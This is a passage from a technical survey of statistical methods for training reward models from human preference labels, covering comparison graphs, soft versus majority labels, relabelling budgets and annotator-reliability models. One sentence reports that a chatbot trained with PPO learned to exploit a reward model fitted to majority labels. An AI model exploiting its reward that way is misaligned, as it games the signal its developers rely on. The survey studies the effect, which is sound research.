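Wide reward gaps also make a comparison graph less informative. Bong and Rinaldo weight each comparison by $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, where d is the true reward gap. The weight is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.045 for a gap of 3, less than a fifth as much. If the spectral gap of the weighted graph is at least 2 log n, where n is the number of responses, the chance that no finite estimate exists is at most $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 6% for 1,000 responses. Developers could use this to plan a dataset, but they would have to guess the reward gaps in advance.

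### Penalties, priors and virtual comparisons

The simplest way to get a finite estimate is to keep rewards between a lower and an upper limit. But in the example where A beat B and B beat C, A's reward rises to the upper limit and C's falls to the lower one, so the limits determine the estimated rewards. Bong and Rinaldo object that the proofs behind this method assume known limits, which developers rarely have.

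A gentler option is to penalize large rewards, usually by subtracting $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$ from the log-likelihood. This is equivalent to placing a normal prior on each reward, with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. In the three-response example, the two labels determine the order of the rewards, but the size of the gaps depends almost entirely on λ. With λ = 1, the gap between neighbours is 0.40, and the model predicts that A beats B 60% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the gap is 1.63 and the prediction rises to 84%.

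A penalty also produces rewards when the comparison graph is disconnected, but these can be misleading. It sets the average reward of each separate group to zero, which treats the groups as equally good without any evidence. If one group contains answers from a strong chatbot and the other from a weak one, the fitted rewards will not show the difference.

Adding virtual comparisons, which are made-up labels, has much the same effect. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) describes how Crowd-BT, a 2013 model for crowdsourced comparisons, adds an imaginary reference item that beats every real item once and loses to it once. All items are then connected through the reference, and each has both won and lost, so the estimate is always finite. A weight λ controls how much the virtual labels count. In the three-response example,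 the gap between neighbours is log 2, or 0.69, at full weight (λ = 1) and log 11, or 2.4, at λ = 0.1. However, in a dataset with one real label for every two responses, virtual labels would outnumber real ones by four to one and, at full weight, would pull every reward strongly towards the reference.

Neither method gives a useful estimate for a response without labels, because both treat responses as unrelated. Gaussian-process preference models use a prior under which responses with similar features, such as wording or length, have similar rewards. Suppose that, under the prior, the reward of a new response D has a correlation of 0.8 with A's reward and is unrelated to B's and C's. If the estimate of A's reward from the labels is 0.40, the estimate for D is 0.32, with more uncertainty than A's. The model gives this uncertainty for every response, which helps in deciding what to label next.

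Edwin Simpson and Iryna Gurevych used such a model in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018), where crowd workers had picked the more convincing of two arguments. It outperformed earlier methods, particularly when data was scarce and unreliable. Exact Gaussian-process calculations become very slow with thousands of items, so Simpson and Gurevych developed an approximation that processes the data in small batches. The method depends on a good measure of similarity. If two arguments share most of their words but one contains a fatal mistake, a prior based on wording will give them similar rewards until there are labels that distinguish them.

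### Sharing parameters through a neural network

Reward models also share evidence between similar responses through the network's weights. Sun and colleagues point out that chatbot data typically has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, while estimating a separate score for each response takes on the order of N log N. For 1,000 responses, that is 500 comparisons against about 7,000. Sun and colleagues add that the best known methods need even more, N log³ N, but Han, Luo and Xu cite a 2022 result that had already reached N log N.

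If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the inputs to the logistic regression are the differences between the two responses' features. The comparison graph no longer has to be connected, but for each feature whose weight the developer wants to learn, some pairs must differ in that feature. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the developer can't learn the weight on politeness from the labels, however many there are. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) makes this requirement an explicit assumption and notes that near-duplicate responses violate it.

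Sharing parameters doesn't guarantee a finite estimate either. A large network can often fit every training label, and the loss then keeps falling as the gaps grow, just as with three responses. In practice developers stop training early or penalise large weights, so the size of the fitted gaps again depends partly on when they stop or how strong the penalty is.

Sun and colleagues prove that this approach can work in principle. Their network takes as input an embedding of each prompt and response, a list of numbers summarising the text. As the number of labels grows, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones, and the rewards approach the true rewards up to a constant. The guaranteed rate is slower for longer embeddings. The proof requires labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, a true reward that varies smoothly with the embedding, few pairs with extremely lopsided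 preferences, and training that comes close to the best possible fit. The theorem does not apply if the embedding leaves out something annotators care about, such as whether a calculation is correct.

They also question whether developers need the Bradley–Terry loss at all, since a reward only has to put responses in the right order to choose the best one. They tried an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. In more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and two datasets, they had each reward model choose the best of 500 responses and scored the choice with a gold reward model. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, which were ahead only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

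The wrong labels in these runs came from choice noise in a simulated annotator, so the result is only weak evidence about label errors. The classifier also ignores which response each one was compared against, so a loss to an excellent response counts the same as a loss to a poor one. This may matter more when responses vary widely in quality.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Once a network shares information between prompts, annotators no longer have to compare two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that comparisons across prompts give better labels. Two responses from one model to one prompt often have similar rewards, which makes annotators' choices between them noisy. In their calculation, if the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, a typical simulated annotator prefers the better response 67% of the time when the standard deviation is 1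 and 78% when it is 2. Pairs from different prompts have larger reward gaps on average, so more of their labels are correct.

In experiments with 40,000 labels in each condition, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt on both datasets. The advantage was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. When the pair was the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model. Most of the advantage disappeared when the best response was paired with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs, which developers normally have, were about as close in reward as the middle-ranked pairs.

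The main weakness of these experiments is that a gold reward model supplied the labels. It scores every response, so it can always rank a necklace recommendation against a bean recipe. A person has no obvious standard for that choice and may instead judge which question was more interesting. The experiments show how much consistent labels across prompts would help, but someone would need to repeat them with human annotators to learn whether people can provide such labels.

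Wider reward gaps may not help, because they make the label more predictable and therefore less informative. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a label's information is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, where $d$ is the reward gap, times the squared difference in features. Responses to different prompts usually have wider gaps, which lowers the first factor, but they also differ in more features, which raises the second. The most informative pairs have similar rewards and very different features.

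### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection uses the labels collected so far to choose which pair to label next. Many methods pick the pair whose score gap is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. For example, if a gap plausibly lies anywhere from 1 to 5, the first response is almost certainly better despite the wide range, whereas a narrower range of −0.5 to 0.7 leaves the winner in doubt. Their simpler algorithm therefore subtracts the size of each estimated gap from its uncertainty and requests a label for the pair with the highest result.

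Their clearest example has d unrelated pairs. One has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A method based on uncertainty alone spreads its labels evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get every winner right. Their method settles the easy pairs quickly and needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets.

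The reduction in labels assumes the goal is to identify the better response in every pair. In the example, half of the 200 labels go to a pair of almost equally good responses, where choosing the wrong one would hardly affect a chatbot's users. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model that does better on their measure affects the language model trained on it.

Choosing pairs based on earlier labels also complicates the statistics, because most theory about the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the choice of comparisons is independent of the rewards (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm keeps its guarantee valid by collecting fresh labels at the end for all the pairs from its main rounds and fitting the final model to those labels alone.

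Han, Goyal and Ma avoid this problem by choosing all the pairs before anyone labels them. This also suits developers, who usually order annotation in large batches. Generating responses is cheap compared with labelling them, so they generate many and use the starting model to work out which pairs would be most informative about the final one. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses each, the trained model came 4–44% closer to the best achievable score with their method than with one competing method, and 58–61% closer than with another. Favouring the responses that the starting model was most likely to produce worked badly.

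They then tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, which has 160,800 labelled pairs. They used DPO to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on 50% or 60% of the pairs, chosen either by their method or arbitrarily. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. Models trained on pairs chosen by the method won more often than those trained on arbitrary pairs in every setting shown. Because these subsets are large, the test is weaker evidence for cases where a developer can afford only a few hundred labels. A smaller experiment with film reviews used just 175 comparisons and also favoured the method, but an automatic sentiment classifier supplied the preferences instead of people.

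Active selection carries a further risk when the annotator is an AI judge. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a judge's errors can balance out over ordinary comparisons but no longer do so once an algorithm changes the mix of comparisons. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to factual questions and underrates long answers to requests for advice. Its average preference for length could look correct, but if an algorithm mostly asked about factual questions, most of the errors it collected would favor long answers. The paper recommends allowing for the judge's errors when choosing the pairs.

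### Getting more than one bit from each comparison

Developers can also ask annotators how much better the preferred response is. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that such ratings carry some information about the gap. One way to use them is to replace $\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ with $\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$, where the margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. This trains the network to score clear winners further above the responses they beat. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Llama 2* and found that it made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. But developers choose the margins, so the fitted gaps partly reflect that choice. Annotators also differ in what they call "much better".

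Response times can be recorded without asking annotators an extra question. In a standard psychological model of choice, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other, and the evidence builds up faster when the reward gap is larger. The probability of each choice then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average decision time for a gap $d$ is proportional to $\tanh(d/2)/(d/2)$. When the gap doubles from 3 to 6, the probability of choosing the higher-reward option rises only from 95% to 99.8%, which is too small a change to detect from a few labels, but the average decision time falls by about 45%. Response times are therefore most useful on easy comparisons, where choices alone give little information about the size of the gap.

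In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran simulations based on three real datasets of choices and response times. Combining choices with response times identified the best option with less data than using choices alone. Response times are harder to use in chatbot annotation, because annotators spend much of the time reading. An annotator may take a minute over an easy choice because one chatbot's reply is 356 words long.

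Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for this kind of noisy signal. It uses response times only to rank comparisons within groups that should be similar in other respects, then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to comparisons ranked as stronger. They report that it learned from fewer comparisons in synthetic tasks with simulated response times. For language models, the reported gains came from using agreement between annotators, which requires several labels for the same comparison.

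## Using several labels for the same comparison

Asking several annotators to compare the same two responses shows how much they disagree, which a single label cannot show. Developers then have to decide how to use the votes in training, and whether the money would have been better spent on labeling new pairs.

### Majority, soft and separate labels

Suppose four annotators compare the two necklace answers and three prefer the short one. A developer can keep only the majority label, a single win for the short answer. The developer can also train on a soft label of 0.75, the fraction of annotators who preferred the short answer, or enter all four labels separately, as three wins and one loss.

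Soft labels and separate labels give the same fit if every comparison has equally many labels. Let d be the reward gap in favour of response A, and let k of m annotators prefer A. The logistic loss for the separate labels is

$$-k\log\sigma(d)-(m-k)\log\sigma(-d) \;=\; m\left[-\tfrac{k}{m}\log\sigma(d)-\left(1-\tfrac{k}{m}\right)\log\sigma(-d)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the loss for the soft label k/m. If m is the same for every comparison, it multiplies the whole loss and doesn't change which rewards fit best, although a penalty on large rewards would have to grow by the same factor to have the same effect. If some comparisons have three labels and others have five, treating each label separately gives more weight to those with five. This is usually right, because five labels give a more precise estimate of the reward gap than three.

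For the necklace pair, both give a gap of log 3, but the majority label, like any single vote, gives no finite estimate. It also makes a three-to-one split look the same as a unanimous one, and it requires a rule for ties when the number of annotators is even.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability. With four annotators, the estimate is crude. At a reward gap of 1, the true probability is 0.73, but all four annotators prefer the better response 29% of the time, which produces a soft label of 1. These errors average out over many comparisons, so they don't bias the fit.

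### How much a majority label loses

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out what a model loses when it is trained only on majority labels. They analyse logistic regression on n examples with m labels each. Their analysis covers comparisons if the reward is a weighted sum of features. They first assume that all annotators share the same weights and that the logistic curve is correct.

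The direction of the weight vector gives the relative importance of the features and determines which response in a pair gets the higher reward. Its length scales all the reward gaps, and so determines how confident the model's predictions are.

With separate labels, the fitted weights approach the true weights in both direction and magnitude. For n comparisons with m labels each, the variance of the direction is proportional to 1/(nm), so using nine labels per comparison instead of one cuts it to a ninth.

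Training on majority labels inflates the fitted reward gaps. At a true gap of 1, each annotator prefers the better response with probability 73%, but a majority of nine annotators prefers it with probability 93.5%. A logistic model needs a gap of 2.7 to predict 93.5%, so it fits 2.7 instead of 1. As the number of annotators m grows, the fitted gaps grow in proportion to √m. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but for every comparison it overestimates the probability that a single annotator prefers the better one.

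Keeping only the majority label also makes the direction less precise than it could be, because a label is informative only if it could have gone either way. When the gap between two responses is wide, the majority of nine annotators almost always favours the better one, so the majority label adds little information. The individual votes still vary, and their split gives some information about the size of the gap. The majority label keeps about 67% of the information in the nine votes at a gap of 0, 32% at a gap of 1, and 3% at a gap of 2.

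With m labels per comparison, the majority vote is uncertain only when the gap between the two options is at most about 1/√m. If gaps are normally distributed, roughly 1/√m of the comparisons fall in that range. The variance of the estimated direction therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√m instead of 1/m.

With nine labels, these orders of magnitude are 1/9 for the variance with separate labels, 1/3 for the variance with majority labels, and a factor of 3 for the inflated gaps. If the reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the exact formulas, which include the constants, give about 0.24 for the variance with majority labels and a factor of about 2.6 for the inflated gaps.

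How much a developer loses by keeping only the majority label for each pair depends on how many pairs are close. If most are nearly tied, majority labels do almost as well as separate ones. If close pairs are very rare, extra votes per pair can even make the estimated direction less precise, because the majority labels become so predictable that the model can fit them all perfectly, and then no finite estimate exists.

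Cheng and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the true length from majority labels without knowing both the number of votes and the shape of the curve. A dataset that contains only majority labels has permanently lost this information, but anyone with the individual labels can still compute the majority labels.

### When the assumed curve is wrong

The advantage of separate labels can reverse if annotators don't follow the logistic curve. Suppose they reverse one label in ten by mistake. A gap of 1 then produces the same votes as an error-free gap of 0.78, and a gap of 3 produces the same votes as an error-free gap of 1.8. Shrinking all the gaps by one factor can't match both, so the fitted curve is a few percentage points too high for some comparisons and too low for others.

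Cheng and colleagues show that the variance of the direction is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(E+\frac{V}{m}\right)$$

where V is the average variance of a single label and E is the average squared misfit between the fitted and the true probabilities. More labels on the same comparison shrink V/m but leave E as it was, because every label on a comparison shares the same misfit. With majority labels, the variance keeps falling in proportion to 1/√m. A large majority depends on which response more than half of the annotators prefer, and hardly at all on the exact shape of the curve. With enough votes, majority labels must therefore win.

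But with the 10% flip rate above and reward gaps that have a standard deviation of 3, the formulas give a crossover at more than a thousand labels per comparison. Preference datasets have three to five, so this kind of misfit is a weak reason to prefer majority labels. The theorem also assumes that annotators share the same underlying rewards, so it doesn't cover annotators who want different things.

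### What experiments found

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on images, for which datasets with dozens of labels per example exist. In the first dataset, people labeled 108 images as one of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels per image. The researchers sampled between 1 and 35 annotators, fitted both kinds of model, and repeated this 100 times. Both improved with more annotators, but the model trained on separate labels made fewer mistakes and more accurately predicted how the annotators split.

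The second dataset had 10,000 everyday images with about 50 labels each. The two methods performed almost equally on the full set, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Separate labels did better on the 441 images where at most 90% of annotators agreed. This only partly fits the theory, which predicts a larger advantage when labels are less noisy.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on three classification datasets with between 7 and 100 annotators per example. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on one dataset and left it practically unchanged on the other two. They also reduced the mismatch between the model's predictions and the annotators' split by 32%, 13% and 16%. These reductions average 20%, although the paper gives the average as 32%.

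Majority labels also produce overconfident models on preference data, but their effect on accuracy is less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on every label separately, then tested both on 500 comparisons. They report accuracies of 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with separate ones, a difference too small to mean much on a test of that size. On comparisons where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the models' average confidence was 79% and 67%, respectively. These confidences correspond to reward gaps of 1.3 and 0.7, a ratio of 1.9. The predicted ratio is about √4, or 2, because MultiPref has four labels per comparison.

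The match may be partly luck. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per comparison, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.2.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with soft labels on four preference datasets. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and PPE-P, two collections of comparisons with known preferred responses. The table shows their results for two of the datasets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

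| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels gave a better Brier score than majority labels in three of the four tests. The exception was RewardBench with MultiPref, where majority labels were also more accurate. RewardBench consists mostly of pairs with a clear winner, where overconfidence does little harm to a model's Brier score. PPE-P is closer to ordinary human preferences, and there the majority model's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time.

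Overconfidence can also matter when developers use the reward model to train a chatbot. Fang and colleagues did this with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the results with a gold reward model. With majority labels from MultiPref, the chatbot's responses soon got worse as it learned to exploit the reward model. They don't report a similarly quick decline for soft labels. One possible reason is that larger reward gaps weaken the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. If so, rescaling the rewards would help. When the reward model was only used to pick the best of several responses, the two kinds of label performed similarly, as expected if they differ mainly in scale.

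### A second label or a new comparison

All these experiments use a fixed set of labels. A developer who is still collecting labels can choose between getting another label for a comparison that already has one and labeling a new comparison.

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and every label enters the fit separately, labelling a new comparison and relabelling an old one reduce the variance equally, because the variance depends only on the total number of labels, nm. If the model's curve is wrong, a new comparison is better, because relabelling doesn't reduce the part of the variance that comes from misfit. Relabelling is even worse when each comparison's labels are replaced by their majority, because the variance then grows in proportion to √m for a fixed total of labels.

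The main argument for relabelling is the cost of a new comparison. Let c be the cost of preparing one and b the cost of a label. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{b}\cdot\frac{V}{E}}$$

labels per comparison. In the example with a 10% flip rate, V/E is about 80. If preparing a comparison costs a tenth as much as a label, the formula suggests about three labels, but this lowers the variance by only 4% relative to one label each. If a new comparison costs as much as a label, for example because experts write the responses, nine labels are best and lower the variance by 39%.

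Chatbot developers are usually in the first situation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of labelling a pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes, while a language model can produce new responses very cheaply. A second annotator has to read both responses too, so a repeated label takes as much work as a new one.

Whether to collect several labels may also depend on the flip rate. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, studied classification problems in which each example has one right answer. They derived an upper limit on a classifier's error for a fixed total number of labels. This limit is lowest with one label per example if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time.

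That model also counts choice noise as error, so the comparable figures for preference data are the flip rates that treat every disagreement as a mistake. The 16% for OpenAI's annotators is just inside the range where a single label is best, and the 25% for Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers is well outside it.

The threshold may reflect the mathematics more than the annotators, because an upper limit on the error can move differently from the error itself. In two experiments, Khetan and colleagues found that labelling as many images as possible, once each, gave the lowest error even with much less accurate annotators. In one, they fixed the total at 1.2 million simulated labels for ImageNet, a large image collection, and varied the number per image from one to nine. In the other, they fixed the total at 35,000 real crowd labels for a collection of everyday scenes and varied the number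 per image from one to seven. These tasks have many possible answers, so random mistakes rarely coincide, but a preference label has only two possible values, which makes wrong labels harder to detect.

A developer may also need repeated labels to estimate annotators' reliability. The standard method compares annotators with one another, and in simulations by Khetan and colleagues it improved when the number of labels per image rose from one to five. Their own method compares each annotator's labels with the model's predictions, so it can work even when each example has only one label, as long as each annotator labels enough examples.

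*ActiveLab* (2023) favours relabelling more strongly. Its algorithm chooses after each round whether to label new examples or check old ones, and relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. But the experiment had only 1,500 unlabelled examples, whereas a chatbot developer can always generate more.

There is less evidence from preference data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small human-checked set barely helped, while adding checked pairs brought steady gains. So new labels can add almost nothing if they are bad enough. This comparison isn't a direct test of relabelling, because the checking process also used AI judges and removed some pairs, and the two options did not cost the same.

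A labeling budget can also buy better labels instead of more labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced weak labels at $0.10 and high-quality ones at $1 on five question-answering tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024. Between those budgets, a mixture could work best.

### A worked budget

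Suppose a developer can afford 45,000 labels and new comparisons are free. The table shows four ways to spread the labels. Every result is relative to one label per comparison, and lower is better. The two variance columns use Cheng and colleagues' formulas, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns use Khetan and colleagues' upper limit on the error.

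| Labels per comparison | Comparisons | Variance, separate labels | Variance, majority labels | Error limit, 10% wrong labels | Error limit, 25% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 5,000 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.89 |

Relabelling is worthwhile only in the last column, where most of the benefit comes from the first two extra labels. A developer who doesn't yet know the flip rate could label 2,000 comparisons three times each and use the agreement rate to decide how to allocate the remaining 39,000 labels.

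## Estimating which annotators are reliable

A single flip rate treats all annotators as equally error-prone. If some annotators are much more accurate than others, a developer can get better estimates from the same labels by giving more weight to those annotators. Most preference questions have no known answer, so the developer has to judge annotators by comparing them with one another.

### Scoring annotators without an answer key

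Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the right answer to each comparison, usually the majority label, and scores each annotator against those answers. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who scored well, and repeats both steps until the scores stop changing.

Suppose annotators X, Y and Z label the same ten comparisons. They all agree on five. Y is outvoted on two, Z on two and X on one. Measured against the majority labels, X is right nine times out of ten, and Y and Z eight times out of ten. That makes the odds of a correct label 9 to 1 for X and 4 to 1 for Y and Z. If their errors are independent and neither response is more likely to be better at the outset, the odds multiply:

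| Comparisons | Votes | Odds that the majority is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All three agree | 9 × 4 × 4 = 144 to 1 | 99% |
| 4 | X and one other outvote the third | 9 × 4 ÷ 4 = 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | Y and Z outvote X | 4 × 4 ÷ 9 = 1.8 to 1 | 64% |

In the second round, each annotator's estimated accuracy is the average probability that their labels are right, which gives 89% for X and 76% for Y and Z. The probability that X is right on the label where Y and Z both disagreed rises from 36% to 45%, because the estimates for Y and Z fell more than the estimate for X. It passes 50% in the fourth round, at which point the method favors X's label over the majority's, and it settles at 72%. The final estimated accuracies are 95% for X and 72% for Y and Z.

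With three annotators the same answer follows directly from how often each pair agrees. If x is X's accuracy and $a_{XY}$ is the agreement rate between X and Y, then

$$(2x-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{XY}-1)(2a_{XZ}-1)}{2a_{YZ}-1}$$

The agreement rates here are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so x is 0.95. The estimate is very fragile with so few comparisons. If X had voted the other way on one of the five unanimous comparisons, all three annotators would have had an estimated accuracy of 72%, and each label on which X disagreed with both others would have had only a 28% chance of being right.

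The procedure is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general way to fit models with hidden variables. The expectation step estimates the hidden answers, and the maximisation step re-estimates everything else. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, set out a version for preference labels in which the true answer can also be a tie. Each annotator j has a table $C^{(j)}$ with the probability of giving label k when the truth is t. With $\pi_t$ for the overall frequency of truth t and $y_{ij}$ for annotator j's label on comparison i, the two steps are

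$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

Here $\gamma_{it}$ is the probability that the true label for comparison i is t, the bracket is 1 if the label was k and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over the comparisons that annotator j labelled. The table can represent habits that a single accuracy figure can't, such as calling a tie to avoid choosing. Each round either raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure may stop at a local maximum.

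Dawid and Skene's method treats every comparison as a separate question. It has no parameter for how close two responses are, so an annotator who happens to get many close pairs will disagree with others more often and look less reliable. Huang and colleagues write that their scores avoid this unfairness, but the scores can do so only to the extent that close pairs are classed as ties.

### Two ways to be unreliable

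The Bradley–Terry model supplies the missing measure of difficulty, because the reward gap shows how hard a pair is. Xi Chen and three co-authors added annotators to it in 2013 with Crowd-BT, which Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, describe as a combination of Bradley–Terry and Dawid–Skene. In Crowd-BT, an annotator makes a Bradley–Terry choice, reports it correctly with probability η, and otherwise reports the reverse. For a reward gap d in favour of response A,

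$$P(\text{A}) = \eta\,\sigma(d) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-d)$$

so 1 − η is the annotator's personal flip rate, and η = ½ means random labels.

The heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model multiplies the gap by a reliability β instead (unrelated to the constant β in DPO):

$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma(\beta d)$$

An annotator with β = 1 follows the ordinary model, and one with β = 0 picks at random. An annotator with β = −1 is an adversary who favours the worse response as consistently as an ideal annotator favours the better one.

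The table shows how often two unreliable annotators would pick the better response, with η and β set so that their rates match at a gap of 1.

| Reward gap | Ideal annotator | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Heterogeneous, β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 97% |

The Crowd-BT and heterogeneous models give nearly the same error rates on hard pairs. On easy pairs, the Crowd-BT annotator still gets one in five wrong, while the heterogeneous annotator makes hardly any mistakes. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who misclick or don't read, since they make label errors at any gap, and the heterogeneous model suits those who read carefully but are less able to distinguish quality, which adds choice noise. At a gap of 6, a wrong label has a probability of 20% under Crowd-BT but only 3% under the heterogeneous model, so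 when the heterogeneous model is fitted, a few careless slips on easy pairs can greatly lower an otherwise good annotator's β.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes BBQ, a model in which an annotator makes a Bradley–Terry choice with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. This is algebraically the same as Crowd-BT with η = (1+q)/2, except that q can't be negative, so BBQ can't represent annotators who are wrong more often than right. Any other difference in performance between the two must come from the priors or the fitting procedure.

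### Fitting rewards and reliabilities together

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the heterogeneous model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. If annotator $s_i$ preferred response $w_i$ to $l_i$ in comparison i, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(r,\beta) = \sum_i \log\sigma(z_i), \qquad z_i = \beta_{s_i}(r_{w_i}-r_{l_i})$$

If the reliabilities were known, this would be an ordinary logistic regression. When both factors in $z_i$ are unknown, the likelihood can have several peaks, so the result can depend on where the fit starts.

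BoRaEM simplifies the problem with an identity that rewrites the logistic function as an average over a hidden quantity, a Pólya–Gamma variable. Once that quantity has a fixed value, each label's log-likelihood is a parabola in $z_i$. The expectation step computes its average for each comparison from the current estimates:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\tanh(z_i/2)}{2z_i}, \qquad \omega_i = \tfrac14 \ \text{ if } z_i = 0$$

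This falls to 0.15 at z = 3 and 0.08 at z = 6. The maximisation step holds the $\omega_i$ constant and looks for the rewards and reliabilities that maximise $\sum_i (z_i - \omega_i z_i^2)/2$. It alternates between two updates.

For fixed rewards, let $d_i = r_{w_i}-r_{l_i}$, which is negative if the label contradicts the current rewards. The best reliability for annotator s, with sums over that person's labels, is

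$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \omega_i d_i^2}$$

For example, an annotator might have a current β of 0.8 and three labels. Two labels agree with the current rewards, at reward gaps of 2 and 1, and the third contradicts a gap of 1. The numerator is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the denominator is about 2.6, so the new β is about 0.77.

For fixed reliabilities, the rewards solve a set of linear equations, one for each response j:

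$$\sum_i \beta_{s_i}^2\,\omega_i\,(r_j - r_{o_i}) = \tfrac12\Big(\sum_{\text{wins of } j}\beta_{s_i} - \sum_{\text{losses of } j}\beta_{s_i}\Big)$$

The sum on the left covers all comparisons that include j, and $o_i$ is the other response. The right-hand side is a weighted count of j's wins minus its losses. A win counts half if the annotator's β is 0.5 and nothing if it is 0, and a win from an annotator with a negative β counts as a loss. The equations have one solution with an average reward of zero if the comparison graph stays connected without the zero-weight labels.

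Two ambiguities remain no matter how many labels are collected. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves the likelihood unchanged, so Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards to a root-mean-square of 1 after each iteration and adjust the reliabilities to match. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the same labels would be equally likely if the good annotators were adversaries and the true order of the responses were reversed. Developers therefore have to assume that most annotators are better than random, and BoRaEM includes this assumption by starting every annotator at β = 0.8.

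The order of the updates also matters because all rewards start at zero. The printed algorithm updates the reliabilities first, when every gap is still zero. The regularised formula would then set every β to zero, and the fit would never move from there. Updating the rewards first avoids this.

Shejole and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every local optimum of the maximisation step lies within a bounded distance of the best solution. The bound shrinks to zero if one set of rewards, scaled by each annotator's β, can match the step's targets exactly. By standard EM theory, the likelihood never falls and the estimates approach a stationary point, though this may be only a local maximum. Neither result shows that the estimates are close to the true rewards or reliabilities.

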